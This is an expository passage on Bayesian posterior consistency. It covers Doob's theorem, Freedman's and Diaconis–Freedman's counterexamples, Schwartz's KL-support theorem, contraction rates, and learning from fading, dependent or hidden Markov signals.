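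Miller's defence is much weaker when the parameter has infinitely many dimensions, for instance when it is an unknown distribution on the whole numbers. No measure on such a space plays the role of length, so no neutral standard guarantees that sets of prior probability zero are small. Miller notes that the exceptional set can be very large even for a prior that looks well chosen, and *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (2026) warns against assuming that only contrived priors cause inconsistency.

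### A practical use: how many groups are there?

Despite its exceptions, the theorem is useful for models too irregular for more precise methods. Suppose a biologist measures the lengths of fish from a lake that contains an unknown number of species. The lengths within each species follow a normal distribution, but the biologist can't tell which species a fish belongs to. The data come from a mixture, a weighted average of the species' distributions. The unknown parameter consists of the number of species and the weight, mean, and variance of each. Its dimension is also unknown, since each additional species adds three numbers.

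Miller (2023), in *Consistency of mixture models with a prior on the number of components*, uses Doob's theorem to show that the posterior converges to the true values of all of these. The theorem doesn't apply directly, because mixtures are not identifiable as they are usually written. Calling the trout "species 1" and the perch "species 2" gives the same distribution of lengths as the opposite labelling. Two components with identical means and variances are also indistinguishable from a single component with their combined weight.

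To remove the ambiguity, Miller orders the components by their parameters and assumes that the prior gives probability zero to two components being identical. The ordered model is identifiable for normal distributions and many other families, so Doob's theorem applies. Miller then translates the result back to the original model. For almost every parameter value under the prior, the posterior probability of the true number of components tends to 1, and the posterior on the weights and component parameters concentrates around the true values, up to relabelling.

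If the prior also gives positive probability to every number of components, and to every positive-volume set of weights and parameters, the exceptions have volume zero. The condition on the number of components is necessary because mixtures of three components have volume zero among mixtures of ten. An observer who was sure there were ten species would therefore have no guarantee of convergence if there were three.

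The same reasoning helps explain a failure of a popular alternative, the Dirichlet process mixture, whose prior assumes infinitely many components. Miller and a co-author had shown earlier that its posterior on the number of components is inconsistent when the true number is finite, even if the biologist is right that each species has normally distributed lengths. This doesn't contradict Doob's theorem, because the prior assigns probability zero to the set of all finite mixtures.

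Agostino Nobile's earlier proof, from 1994, also relied on Doob's theorem, but it required the components to have densities that vary continuously with their parameters. Miller's version requires neither densities nor continuity. There is still no way to check whether a particular mixture is an exception, which Miller calls perhaps the biggest weakness of the result. A more practical problem is that real data rarely come from exactly the assumed family. If the lengths within each species are slightly skewed, the posterior may add components to fit the skew, and Miller advises treating any conclusion about the number of components with "extreme skepticism".

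Doob's theorem also has the advantage of applying directly to parameters. *Bayesian Deep Generative Models for Multiplex Networks with Multiscale Overlapping Clusters* (2024) compares it with a later theorem by the statistician Lorraine Schwartz, which guarantees convergence to the true distribution of the data at values that meet an explicit condition on the prior. To learn the parameters of a network model using Schwartz's theorem, a researcher must also show that distributions close to the true one come from parameters close to the true ones. Doob's theorem requires only identifiability, but convergence may fail at exceptional parameter values that nobody has located.

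## Infinitely many possible values: when convergence holds at the true one

Doob's theorem leaves open whether beliefs will converge at the value that happens to be true. There is a simple test when each signal has finitely many possible outcomes, as with a coin or a die. In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963), David Freedman proved that with i.i.d. signals the posterior is consistent at exactly the distributions in the prior's support, meaning those whose every neighbourhood has positive prior probability. An observer whose prior gives every interval of biases positive probability therefore learns the bias of any coin. But Freedman also showed that the test fails once signals have infinitely many possible outcomes.

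### Certain of the wrong distribution

Let the signals be positive whole numbers, and let the parameter be their unknown distribution. If a coin lands heads with probability p, the number of tosses up to and including the first head has a geometric distribution. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, describe a prior that Freedman built for the case where the true distribution is geometric with p = 1/4. The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, yet the posterior almost surely converges to certainty that the distribution is geometric with p = 3/4, which has mean 4/3 instead of the true mean of 4.

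A simple prior has the same effect. It puts half its probability on the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4 and spreads the other half over truncated copies of the truth. Copy k keeps the truth's relative probabilities for the numbers 1 to k and gives larger numbers probability zero. As k grows, the copies come arbitrarily close to the truth, so every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability. But the copies' prior weights fall extremely fast, in proportion to e^(−2^k).

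After ten signals, the largest is typically about 10, which rules out every copy with k below 10. The surviving copies have a combined prior weight of roughly e^(−1,024). Each signal favours the truth over the wrong geometric distribution by an average factor of 9, so ten signals favour it by only 9^10, or about e^22. After 100 signals this factor is about e^220, but the largest signal is now about 18, and the surviving copies have a prior weight of roughly e^(−262,000). After t signals, the exponent of the evidence for the truth is proportional to t, while the exponent of the prior penalty grows roughly like t^2.4, so the observer always ends up favouring the wrong distribution.

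Freedman's theorem is much more general. If the true distribution gives positive probability to infinitely many outcomes, then for any wrong distribution there is a prior that puts positive probability near the truth but leads the observer to become certain of the wrong distribution. Freedman explains that a finite history contains information about only finitely many outcomes, while the observer must draw conclusions about all of them. Conclusions about the other outcomes come from the prior, and "a serious prejudice about the shape of the tails" is disastrous. In the example, the observer is almost sure at first that any distribution resembling the truth stops at a small number, so each new record high is further evidence against the whole group.

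### How common are such priors?

In 1965 Freedman showed that, in a topological sense, such failures are typical. For distributions on the whole numbers, the pairs of a true distribution and a prior that give a consistent posterior form a set of the first category, which means that countably many nowhere dense sets cover it. A set is nowhere dense if every open set contains a smaller open set that misses it. The rational numbers, for example, are a set of the first category on the real line.

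This sense of "typical" can conflict with the observer's own. Freedman's 1963 paper includes a prior that gives every open set positive probability, but whose posterior is consistent only on a set of the first category. By Doob's theorem, that set has prior probability 1.

The example also counts against a defence of Doob's theorem. Lijoi, Prünster and Walker (2004), in *Extending Doob's consistency theorem to nonparametric densities*, argue that the exceptions are "just single densities", isolated from one another, when the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every density. They measure closeness by the Hellinger distance, the square root of ∫(√f − √g)² for densities f and g. But such a prior guarantees only that the exceptions contain no open set. On the whole numbers, convergence in Hellinger distance is the same as ordinary convergence of distributions, so Freedman's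 prior meets their condition and still has exceptions almost everywhere in the topological sense.

Good priors can still be easy to find. Diaconis and Freedman describe a "stick-breaking" prior, which breaks a random fraction off a stick of length 1 to give the probability of the number 1, then a random fraction off what remains to give the probability of 2, and so on, with independent fractions. Each fraction is the probability that a signal equals i given that it is at least i, so the observer learns it like the bias of a separate coin. When the truth is geometric with parameter 1/4, every fraction is 1/4. If 25 of 100 signals are 1s, an observer who starts with uniform priors on the fractions estimates the first one at 26/102, or 0.255, and the tail doesn't affect that estimate.

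The posterior from this prior is consistent at every distribution. An observer can also choose any prior for the first N probabilities and use stick-breaking only for the rest. Priors with this consistency therefore exist arbitrarily close to any given prior, which makes the 1965 result a poor guide to how often a careful observer's beliefs would fail to converge to the truth.

Freedman built the bad priors on purpose, and Diaconis and Freedman reply to what they report as the usual Bayesian objection, that nobody would ever use such priors, with a more natural example. A Dirichlet prior, which is a stick-breaking prior whose fractions have particular beta distributions, is consistent on the whole numbers by itself. But mixing it with a point mass on one long-tailed distribution can produce an inconsistent prior. Such mixtures resemble the priors that the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed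 for testing whether a particular hypothesis is exactly true.

### Estimating a location

In Diaconis and Freedman's best-known example, each signal is a number θ plus a random error, and the errors have an unknown distribution symmetric around zero. The observer has a standard normal prior on θ and an independent Dirichlet prior on the error distribution, made symmetric and centred on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The true value of θ is 0. For some smooth error densities with three peaks, the observer's estimate doesn't converge. After many signals, it is close to either some number γ or −γ, each with probability about 1/2. The mean and median of the signals both converge to 0.

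The Dirichlet prior barely helps the observer learn the error distribution here, though that is its purpose. A distribution drawn from this prior is discrete with probability 1, so it would produce repeated values. When all the signals differ, the observer's estimate is an average of two others, one that treats the errors as if they were known to be Cauchy and one that averages the midpoints of pairs of signals. For the troublesome densities, the Cauchy estimate dominates this average.

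To see why that estimate fails, suppose the errors are 2 or −2 with equal probability, and the observer is sure that they are Cauchy. The likelihood of location θ for one signal at 2 and one at −2 is proportional to

1 / [(1 + (2 − θ)²)(1 + (2 + θ)²)].

This is 1/25 at θ = 0 but 1/16 at θ = √3 and θ = −√3, where it is highest. A hundred evenly split signals therefore favour each of those two locations over the truth by about 5 billion to 1. Each surplus signal at 2 multiplies the odds on √3 over −√3 by about 14. After 100 signals, one value has typically appeared about eight more times than the other, so the observer is nearly certain of one wrong location. When the lead changes, the observer becomes nearly certain of the other. Diaconis and Freedman smooth this two-point distribution into a density, so that no two signals coincide.

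The estimate fails to converge only when the error distribution is unusual. It converges if the density rises to a single peak and then falls. Diaconis and Freedman recommend testing a prior on imaginary data before using it, which would expose the problem. They accept that someone with a sharp prior should use it and ignore exceptions of prior probability zero. But they warn people who choose a prior for convenience in a problem with very many unknowns that "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

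### Schwartz's theorem

Both failures involve priors that give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth in the ordinary sense. Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, found a stricter condition that works, based on KL divergence. The value θ₀ is in the KL support of the prior if, for every ε > 0,

P( D(θ₀, θ) < ε ) > 0,

where the probability is the prior one. If the signals are i.i.d. with densities and θ₀ is in the KL support, the posterior probability of every weak neighbourhood of the true distribution tends to 1, almost surely under P^θ₀. A weak neighbourhood contains the distributions that give nearly the same expectations as the truth to finitely many bounded continuous functions of the signal. For signals on the real line, this amounts to having nearly the same cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives the probability of a signal at or below each number.

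The condition fails in both examples. Every truncated copy of the geometric distribution has infinite divergence from the truth, because the true distribution can produce numbers that the copy rules out. The smallest divergence in that prior is therefore that of the wrong geometric distribution, which is log 9, or about 2.2. In the location problem, the Dirichlet prior puts all its probability on discrete distributions, which have infinite KL divergence from any density.

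#### The proof

Let B be a set of parameter values whose distributions lie outside a weak neighbourhood of the truth, and let L_t(θ) be the likelihood ratio P^θ(h_t)/P^θ₀(h_t), computed with densities if the signals are continuous. Then

P(B | h_t) = ∫_B L_t(θ) p(dθ) / ∫_Θ L_t(θ) p(dθ).

The KL condition keeps the denominator from falling too fast. If D(θ₀, θ) is below ε, the law of large numbers implies that L_t(θ) eventually stays above e^(−εt). The KL condition gives such values of θ positive prior probability for every ε > 0, so the denominator eventually exceeds e^(−βt) for every β > 0.

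For the numerator, we need a statistical test that separates θ₀ from all of B at once, with error probabilities that fall exponentially. *Schwartz's Theorem and weak posterior consistency* explains how to construct one. The complement of any weak neighbourhood is a finite union of sets, on each of which some function g, with values between 0 and 1, has a mean that is always at least ε above its true mean or always at least ε below it. It is enough to consider the case where B is one such set, say one where the means are too high. The test rejects θ₀ if the average of g over the signals exceeds its true mean by more than ε/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of wrongly rejecting θ₀ is at most e^(−tε²/2), and so is the probability of wrongly accepting it under any θ in B.

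Almost surely under P^θ₀, the test rejects θ₀ only finitely often, so we can ignore the histories where it rejects. On histories where it accepts, multiplying by L_t(θ) converts probabilities under θ₀ into probabilities under θ. The expected numerator is therefore the average over B of the probability that the test wrongly accepts θ₀, which is at most e^(−tε²/2). Choosing β well below ε²/2 makes the ratio tend to zero exponentially fast.

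The test is an ordinary non-Bayesian procedure. More generally, according to *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* (2008), proofs that beliefs converge to the truth usually rely on assumptions under which non-Bayesian methods also converge.

#### Convergence without KL support

Schwartz's condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one of her examples, θ lies between 0 and 1/2, and the signals are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 if θ = 0. For positive θ, the density is extremely low on a short stretch from 0 to θ and constant above 2θ. As θ falls towards 0, the density approaches the uniform density almost everywhere, but its divergence from the uniform density grows without limit, because a signal very close to 0 is overwhelming evidence against that positive θ. So 0 is not in the KL support of a uniform prior on θ.

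The posterior from that prior is nevertheless consistent at 0. After t signals, probably none has fallen in the low stretch for values of θ far below 1/t, so these values fit as well as the truth. Their probability under a uniform prior shrinks only polynomially, while the evidence against larger values grows exponentially. If the prior density in the same model instead falls to zero fast enough near 0, the larger values outweigh the smaller ones in the posterior, making it inconsistent.

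### When the right distribution isn't enough

An observer may learn the distribution of the signals without learning the parameter, even if the parameter is identifiable. In another of Schwartz's examples, θ lies in the interval from 1 up to but not including 2. Signals are uniform between 0 and 1 if θ = 1, and between 0 and 2/θ otherwise, so values of θ just below 2 give almost the same distribution as θ = 1. If θ = 1 and the prior is uniform, the posterior density after t signals is proportional to θ^t, which concentrates near 2 as t grows. The posterior mean is 1.83 after ten signals and 1.98 after 100. The maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed history most probable, is exactly 1 throughout. If the prior gave θ = 1 positive probability, the posterior would converge to 1.

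If the parameter is an unknown density, the gap is more serious, because two densities can be far apart even when their CDFs nearly match. Suppose the true density is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the interval is divided into 2N equal cells. Some densities equal 2 on half of the cells and 0 on the others. When N is large, each of these has nearly the same CDF as the true density. About one in 2^t of them equals 2 at every one of the first t signals, and its likelihood is 2^t times that of the true density. The group's average likelihood therefore stays close to the likelihood of the true density. As more signals rule out the coarser densities, finer ones that still fit the signals take their place.

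By contrast, the likelihood ratio falls exponentially for any particular smooth density that is close to, but not exactly, uniform. If the prior gives little enough weight to smooth densities near the truth and enough weight to finely oscillating ones, the posterior keeps returning to densities that are zero on half their domain. Barron, Schervish and Wasserman used densities like these to construct a counterexample in which the truth is in the KL support.

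To rule this out, statisticians limit the number of densities that the prior takes seriously. Choi and Ramamoorthi compare three such conditions and show that the following one is the weakest. For each date t, choose a set Θ_t of densities, called a sieve, so that

- the prior probability outside Θ_t is at most a constant times e^(−βt), and
- at most e^(βt) small balls are enough to cover Θ_t.

The logarithm of the number of balls is the entropy of the sieve. Each ball away from the truth has a test with exponentially small errors, and if β is small enough, the errors of all the tests together are still exponentially small. In the example, there are about 4^N densities with 2N cells, so the sieve can include them only while N is below a small multiple of t. The prior must give all the finer densities exponentially little weight.

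*New approaches to Bayesian consistency* (Walker, 2004) gives conditions that don't need a sieve. In Choi and Ramamoorthi's version, it is enough that countably many sets of arbitrarily small diameter cover the space and that the square roots of their prior probabilities have a finite sum. All these conditions are sufficient for convergence, whereas *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) studies what must go wrong for the posterior to fail to converge to the true density when that density is in the KL support.

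### Models with finitely many dimensions

Bariletto and colleagues answer that question for models with finitely many dimensions. They call a model sequentially identifiable at θ₀ if, for any sequence of parameter values θ_1, θ_2, and so on,

P^θ_j → P^θ₀ weakly implies θ_j → θ₀.

Ordinary identifiability means that no other value gives exactly the true distribution. Sequential identifiability also requires that no values far from θ₀ give distributions arbitrarily close to the true one. The main theorem is that the posterior is consistent at θ₀ if θ₀ is in the KL support and the model is sequentially identifiable there. The proof is short because Schwartz's theorem implies that the posterior concentrates on distributions weakly close to the true one, and sequential identifiability ensures that all of those come from parameter values near θ₀.

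The condition is often easy to check. Suppose the signals are uniform between 0 and θ, where θ is any positive number. As θ grows without limit, the distribution keeps spreading out and does not converge. As θ tends to zero, it collapses to a point. The distribution does not approach a uniform distribution with positive θ in either case. Bariletto and colleagues also verify the condition for mixtures of a fixed number of normal distributions. So if the biologist measuring fish knows the number of species, the posterior converges to the true mixture density for every true parameter value in the KL support, not just for almost every value under the prior.

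#### Why inconsistency requires oscillation

Bariletto and colleagues prove that if a sequence of densities stays a fixed distance from the true density while its CDFs converge to the true CDF, the densities must cross the true one more and more often. Suppose a density exceeds the true one on m separate intervals and gives them δ more probability in total than the true density does. At least one interval then has an excess of at least δ/m, so the two CDFs must differ by at least δ/(2m) at one of its ends. If the CDFs converge while δ stays fixed, m must grow without limit. A mixture of five normal densities can cross another such mixture only a limited number of times, so a sequence of these mixtures can't stay a fixed distance from a true density of the same kind while its CDFs converge to the true CDF.

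They illustrate the theorem with signals between 0 and 1 and the density

f_θ(x) = (1 + cos θx) / (1 + (sin θ)/θ), for θ ≥ 0,

where θ = 0 gives the uniform density. As θ grows, the density oscillates ever faster between 0 and about 2, and its CDF approaches the uniform one.

Maximum likelihood fails in this model whatever the true value is. For almost any set of t signals, some enormous θ puts a peak of the cosine very close to every signal, by Dirichlet's theorem on approximating several numbers by fractions at once. The likelihood of that θ is close to 2^t. As t grows, this eventually exceeds the likelihood of every θ below any fixed bound, so the estimate diverges to infinity. For example, if the true value is 2π, the density is 1 + cos 2πx. After 20 signals, the true value typically has a likelihood of about 460, while some much larger θ has a likelihood of about a million.

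The posterior is consistent at every positive θ if the prior gives positive probability to every interval. Under θ = 2π, 41% of signals fall below 1/4, but under a very large θ only about 25% do, and by Schwartz's theorem the observer will detect the difference. The likelihood's peaks have little effect on the posterior because they are extremely narrow, and the posterior weights each peak by its width as well as its height. Maximum likelihood uses only the height.

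However, there are non-Bayesian methods other than maximum likelihood. An estimator that chooses the θ whose CDF is closest to the observed frequencies would also converge at every positive θ, for the same reason as the posterior.

Signals are uniform at θ = 0 and nearly uniform at very large θ, so sequential identifiability fails at 0. Bariletto and colleagues prove that the posterior is still consistent at 0 if 0 is in the prior's KL support and the prior density falls at least as fast as θ^−(1+α) for some positive α. Under uniform signals, the expected likelihood ratio of every θ is 1, so the expected contribution of values above e^(ct) equals their prior probability, which is exponentially small in t. A separate argument covers values below e^(ct).

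#### The older conditions

For more than fifty years, the standard way to prove consistency in such models was to check conditions Andrew Walker published in 1969. The densities must be zero at the same points for every θ. The log density must change smoothly with θ, and the change must be small on average under every possible truth. If Θ is unbounded, distant values of θ must fit worse than the truth on average, even when the distant value is chosen separately for each signal. Together with a positive, continuous prior density, these conditions make the maximum likelihood estimate converge and the posterior concentrate around it.

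The cosine model breaks the first condition because its zeros move with θ, and the last because, for any given signal, some large θ puts a peak there. The uniform model on the interval from 0 to θ also breaks the first. The older conditions therefore exclude both models, even though their posteriors are consistent. They do so because they are meant to prevent the overfitting that harms maximum likelihood, which is a different problem from the one that harms posteriors.

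#### Is failure really implausible?

Bariletto and colleagues claim that only a modeller who already knew the truth could make such a model fail. This is persuasive for ordinary models, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that parameter values converge exactly when the densities do. Schwartz's model on the interval from 1 to 2 violates this, and its posterior is inconsistent at θ = 1 without any oscillation. That failure is mild, because the observer's forecasts are still right and only the parameter value is wrong. The second assumption is KL support. Schwartz's other one-parameter example shows that a prior density that vanishes too quickly near the truth can by itself prevent convergence.

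The claim that a modeller would need to know the truth is weaker than it looks. An astronomer looking for a regular pulse in photon arrival times might well use a density like the cosine one, with θ = 0 meaning no pulse. The uniform density is then the natural centre of the model and quite possibly the truth. The astronomer can rely mainly on the result about θ = 0, which requires only a prior that doesn't give too much weight to extremely high frequencies.

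The conclusion also applies only if the whole model has finitely many dimensions. In Diaconis and Freedman's location problem, the quantity of interest is a single number, but the unknown error distribution makes the model infinite-dimensional.

### How fast the posterior narrows

In a smooth model with finitely many dimensions, the posterior eventually looks like a normal distribution whose spread shrinks like 1/√t. This is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. For a single parameter, the standard deviation is approximately

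1/√(t I(θ₀)),

where I(θ₀) is the Fisher information, a measure of how quickly the distribution of signals changes with θ. The KL divergence from θ₀ to a nearby value θ₀ + d is about I(θ₀)d²/2. After t signals, the log odds against that value are therefore typically about t I(θ₀)d²/2, which becomes substantial once d is larger than about 1/√t. For a coin with a bias of 0.7, I is 1/(0.7 × 0.3), and the formula gives standard deviations of 0.046 after 100 tosses and 0.0145 after 1,000, close to the exact values for a uniform prior.

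The limiting shape doesn't depend on the prior, provided the prior density is smooth and positive near the truth. Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*, adds that the Bayes and maximum likelihood estimates are then close, and that Bayesian intervals have good frequentist coverage, meaning that a 95% posterior interval contains the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. But Freedman shows that these results fail even in the simplest infinite-dimensional models.

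Without smoothness, learning can be faster. If signals are uniform between 0 and θ₀, the divergence from θ₀ to a slightly larger value θ₀ + d is about d/θ₀, proportional to d rather than d². The posterior's spread then shrinks like 1/t, so 100 times as many signals make it 100 times narrower rather than ten.

Learning is usually slower in larger models. The contraction rate is the speed at which a ball around the truth can shrink while still holding almost all the posterior probability. Guaranteeing a rate takes more than KL support, which requires only some prior probability near the truth. Roughly, for a radius of r after t signals, the prior must give probability at least e^(−tr²) to distributions within r of the truth, and the entropy of the sieve must be at most about tr².

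Suppose the unknown is a density on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope has a known bound. Describing it to within r takes a histogram with about 1/r bars, each with a height accurate to about r. A prior that treats the heights as roughly independent puts a probability of about r^(1/r) on densities within r of the true one. Setting that equal to e^(−tr²) and ignoring logarithms gives r of about t^(−1/3). Ten times the accuracy then requires about 1,000 times as many signals, compared with 100 times for a coin's bias.

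No single convergence rate applies to all priors on densities. Lijoi and colleagues state such a rate. In their result, the average Hellinger distance between the observer's forecast and the true density falls roughly like t^(−1/4), with probability close to 1 under the observer's own measure. But their proof assumes that the history at each date determines a set that is sure to contain the true density and is already shrinking at the required speed, and such sets need not exist.

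A counterexample is a density that equals 1 plus bumps and dips at ever finer scales. Scale j has 2^j cells, and a fair coin toss in each determines which half is raised and which is lowered. The bumps at scale j have size proportional to 1/j². After t signals, most cells at scales finer than about log₂ t are still empty, so the observer knows nothing about their coin tosses. The squared distance from the truth therefore falls no faster than about 1/(log t)³. An observer with 1,000 signals needs about 6,000 in total to halve this bound, and one with a million needs about 36 million.

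## Signals that fade, depend on one another or depend on the learner's choices

Most of the results so far assume that signals are i.i.d. given θ, so each adds as much evidence on average as the last. Signals can also become less informative over time, depend on one another or stop when the observer loses interest in them. Each of these can prevent an observer with the right model from learning even whether θ is A or B.

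### Signals that lose quality

Suppose the signals are still independent given θ, but their distributions change over time in a way the observer knows. The affinity of the t-th signal measures how alike its distributions are under A and B:

ρ_t = Σ √(P_t^A(x) P_t^B(x)), summing over the possible signals x.

The affinity is 1 if the signal has the same distribution under both values, and 0 if it always reveals which one is true. The squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions is H_t² = 2(1 − ρ_t).

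In 1948 the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani proved a theorem that leaves only two possibilities when no signal is conclusive, meaning that every signal possible under one value is also possible under the other:

- If the sum of the H_t² is infinite, the posterior on the true value almost surely tends to 1, whichever value is true.
- If the sum is finite, the observer almost surely never becomes certain of either value, even in the limit.

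Suzuki states the theorem using the product of the affinities, which is zero exactly when this sum is infinite.

To see why the product matters, let ρ be the affinity of the two distributions over whole histories. For independent signals, ρ = ρ_1 × ρ_2 × … × ρ_t. An observer with even prior odds who guesses the likelier value is wrong with probability

½ Σ min(P^A(h_t), P^B(h_t)), summing over histories.

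The smaller of two numbers is at most their geometric mean, so the chance of error is at most ρ/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is also at least ρ²/4. The chance of error therefore tends to zero exactly when ρ does.

When signals are independent, the observer either learns with probability 1 or fails to learn with probability 1. These bounds don't explain why, but Kolmogorov's zero–one law does. Any single signal changes the likelihood ratio only by a finite positive factor, so no finite set of signals can determine whether the ratio tends to zero. The law gives any such event probability 0 or 1 when the signals are independent. *Equivalence-Singularity Dichotomies from Zero-One Laws* (LePage and Mandrekar, 1972) derives Kakutani's result in this way, along with a similar one for Gaussian processes.

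#### Two rates of fading

Suppose the t-th signal matches the parameter with probability 1/2 + d_t, where d_t shrinks towards zero. The affinity is √(1 − 4d_t²), so H_t² is about 4d_t². The observer learns θ exactly when the sum of the d_t² is infinite.

If d_t = 1/(4√t), then d_t² = 1/(16t), which has an infinite sum, so the observer learns. If d_t = 1/(4t), then d_t² = 1/(16t²), which has a finite sum. In both cases the signal's accuracy starts at 0.75 and tends to 0.5. The table shows the approximate chance of a wrong guess when the prior odds are even.

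| Signals seen | d_t = 1/(4√t) | d_t = 1/(4t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

With the faster fading, all the signals after the first together reduce the chance of error by only about one percentage point. At least four later signals must disagree with the first before the observer favors the other value.

When signals fade at the slower rate, the observer learns only by giving better signals more weight. After t signals, matches outnumber mismatches by about √t on average, but random variation in that lead is also about √t. An observer who simply followed the majority would therefore be wrong about 16% of the time, however many signals there were.

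#### Identifiable but impossible to learn

In the faster case, θ is identifiable from the first signal alone, but the observer cannot learn it by Bayes' rule or any other method. Dufour and Hsiao cite a 1978 note by Arne Gabrielsen for "pathological cases" of this general kind.

Choi and Ramamoorthi give a regression example in which Doob's theorem fails. Each signal is βx_t plus standard normal noise, where β is unknown and the observer knows the inputs x_t. If the squares of the inputs have a finite sum, even infinitely many signals can't distinguish any two values of β with certainty. With x_t = 1/t and a standard normal prior on β, the posterior variance falls from 1 to a limit of about 0.38. This happens for every value of β, so the failure isn't confined to a set of values with prior probability zero. With x_t = 1/√t, the variance tends to zero, but it is still about 0.065 after a million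 signals.

In 1965 Lawrence Shepp proved that the same sum-of-squares condition holds for any independent, identically distributed noise with finite Fisher information, not just normal noise. *On consistent statistical procedures in regression* (Yatracos, 2006) extends the result to random inputs.

Inputs can also fade in ordinary data, where nobody designed them to. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics*, estimate how quickly commuters revise their estimates of each route's travel cost. If costs vary for a few weeks and then stay constant, the commuters' estimates settle at the actual costs. The effect of the revision rate on their choices then shrinks geometrically, so the squared effects have a finite sum, and no amount of later data determines the rate.

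To rule this out, Wu and colleagues assume "persistent excitation", which requires that, for parameter values at least a given distance from the truth, the average daily KL divergence stay above some positive number. This condition is sufficient for learning but stronger than necessary. When d_t = 1/(4√t), the observer still learns even though the average divergence per signal tends to zero.

*Identifiability and Consistent Estimability in Econometric Models* (Seifert and Deistler, 1978) gives conditions under which identifiability and consistency are equivalent almost everywhere. Such conditions must exclude the fading regression, where β is identifiable but no estimator is consistent.

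#### When some signals are conclusive

*On Kakutani's Dichotomy Theorem for Infinite Products of not Necessarily Independent Functions* (Ritter, 1979) gives a one-sided version of the theorem, which requires only that every signal possible under A is also possible under B. Either the full sequence of signals distinguishes A from B with certainty, or the observer never becomes certain of A when A is true.

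For example, the sound machine might still never make a defective part, while the faulty machine makes its t-th part defective with probability 1/(t + 1)² instead of 1/10. The faulty machine then has a 50% chance of never making a defective part. If an inspector starts with even odds and sees only good parts, the probability they assign to the machine being sound therefore rises towards two-thirds and never exceeds it. This always happens when the machine is sound. When it is faulty, half the time a defective part proves it, and otherwise the inspector concludes that it is probably sound.

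### Signals that depend on one another

When signals depend on one another, their order can matter as well as their counts.

Under A, a coin is fair and its tosses are independent. Under B, the first toss is fair, but each later toss repeats the previous outcome with probability 0.9. Under both values, each toss on its own is equally likely to be heads or tails, and the long-run share of heads is one half. The values differ in how often consecutive tosses match, so each repeat multiplies the odds on B by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each change divides them by 5.

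The histories HHHHHTTTTT and HHTHTTHHTT each contain five heads and five tails. The first has eight repeats and one change, which favours B by 22 to 1. The second has four repeats and five changes, which favours A by about 300 to 1.

Given θ, whether a toss repeats the previous one is independent of whether other tosses do, so the i.i.d. proof applies to the sequence of repeats and changes. The observer therefore learns θ exponentially fast. An observer who kept only the total number of heads would not learn θ, because that total varies only about three times as much under B as under A, which is weak evidence. That observer's guess would still be wrong about 26% of the time in the limit.

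#### The general criterion

Two distributions over infinite histories are mutually singular if some set of histories has probability 1 under one and probability 0 under the other. In the coin example, the histories in which the share of repeats tends to 0.9 form such a set.

Yatracos relies on a 1955 theorem by the statistician Charles Kraft, which holds whether or not the signals are independent. It says that three conditions are equivalent:

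- the two distributions are mutually singular,
- the affinity of the two distributions over histories tends to zero, and
- there is a consistent test, meaning one whose chance of error tends to zero under each value.

The error bounds above do not rely on independence, so they show why the last two are equivalent. If θ has finitely many possible values, each with positive prior probability, the observer individually learns θ exactly when every pair of values gives mutually singular distributions.

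With infinitely many values, being able to separate any two of them may not be enough. Choi and Ramamoorthi's version of Doob's theorem needs a set of histories for each value, with no overlap between sets and each set having probability 1 under its own value. They warn that getting from pairs to such a family "can be formidable". They obtain one for a regression with an unknown intercept, an unknown slope and noise of unknown symmetric distribution. Their proof requires infinitely many inputs above some positive number and infinitely many below its negative, so that an error in the slope can't keep cancelling an error in the intercept. It also requires the noise density to be positive and continuous at zero.

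Repeated tests on a single blood sample fail the criterion. Suppose the sample reflects the patient's true condition with probability 0.9, and each test reads the sample correctly with probability 0.95. Many tests will establish what the sample contains, but not whether it is misleading. With even prior odds, the doctor's probability for the condition indicated by the sample converges to 0.9, and that condition is the wrong one in 10% of cases. If the doctor takes a fresh sample for every test, each result is an independent signal of accuracy 0.86, and the doctor learns the truth.

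Dependence also allows outcomes that Kakutani's theorem rules out. Suppose a hidden coin toss at the start determines whether all the signals have accuracy 0.7 or all are pure noise. The observer then learns θ with probability one half, and otherwise the observer's belief returns to the prior in the limit. No signal is conclusive, but the zero–one law doesn't apply because the initial toss affects every signal.

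#### Hidden Markov signals

In a hidden Markov process, an unseen state changes over time and determines the distribution of each signal. There are finitely many states, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. For instance, a shop's daily sales might depend on whether a competitor is running a promotion that the shopkeeper can't see.

If the process can get from every hidden state to every other, the share of dates at which a given finite pattern of signals begins converges almost surely to a fixed number. Two values of θ therefore give mutually singular distributions if at least one pattern has different long-run frequencies under them. If every pattern has the same long-run frequency under both values, the two distributions can differ only in how the process starts, which a long history may not reveal.

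Cripps and colleagues assume in their 2011 paper that the frequencies of pairs of successive signals differ between the two values of θ. They describe this condition as necessary and sufficient for identifying θ, but it is only sufficient. Suppose that under A a fair coin is tossed independently, while under B the first two tosses are fair and independent, and each later toss makes the number of heads in the last three tosses even with probability 0.9. All four pairs of successive outcomes have probability 1/4 under both values. But three successive tosses contain an even number of heads with probability 0.5 under A and 0.9 under B, so the observer can learn θ from triples. The mistake doesn't affect their theorem, which only needs the condition to be sufficient.

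In general, the likelihood of a history is a sum over every sequence of hidden states that could have produced it. Cripps and colleagues simplify the problem in two ways. The first is to assume that a particular signal always appears in one hidden state and never in any other. Whenever it appears, the process restarts from a known state. The signals between consecutive restarts form a block, and the blocks are i.i.d. given θ, so the observer can treat each block as a single signal. The blocks can be arbitrarily long, but their average length is finite and the evidence in a block is at most proportional to its length.

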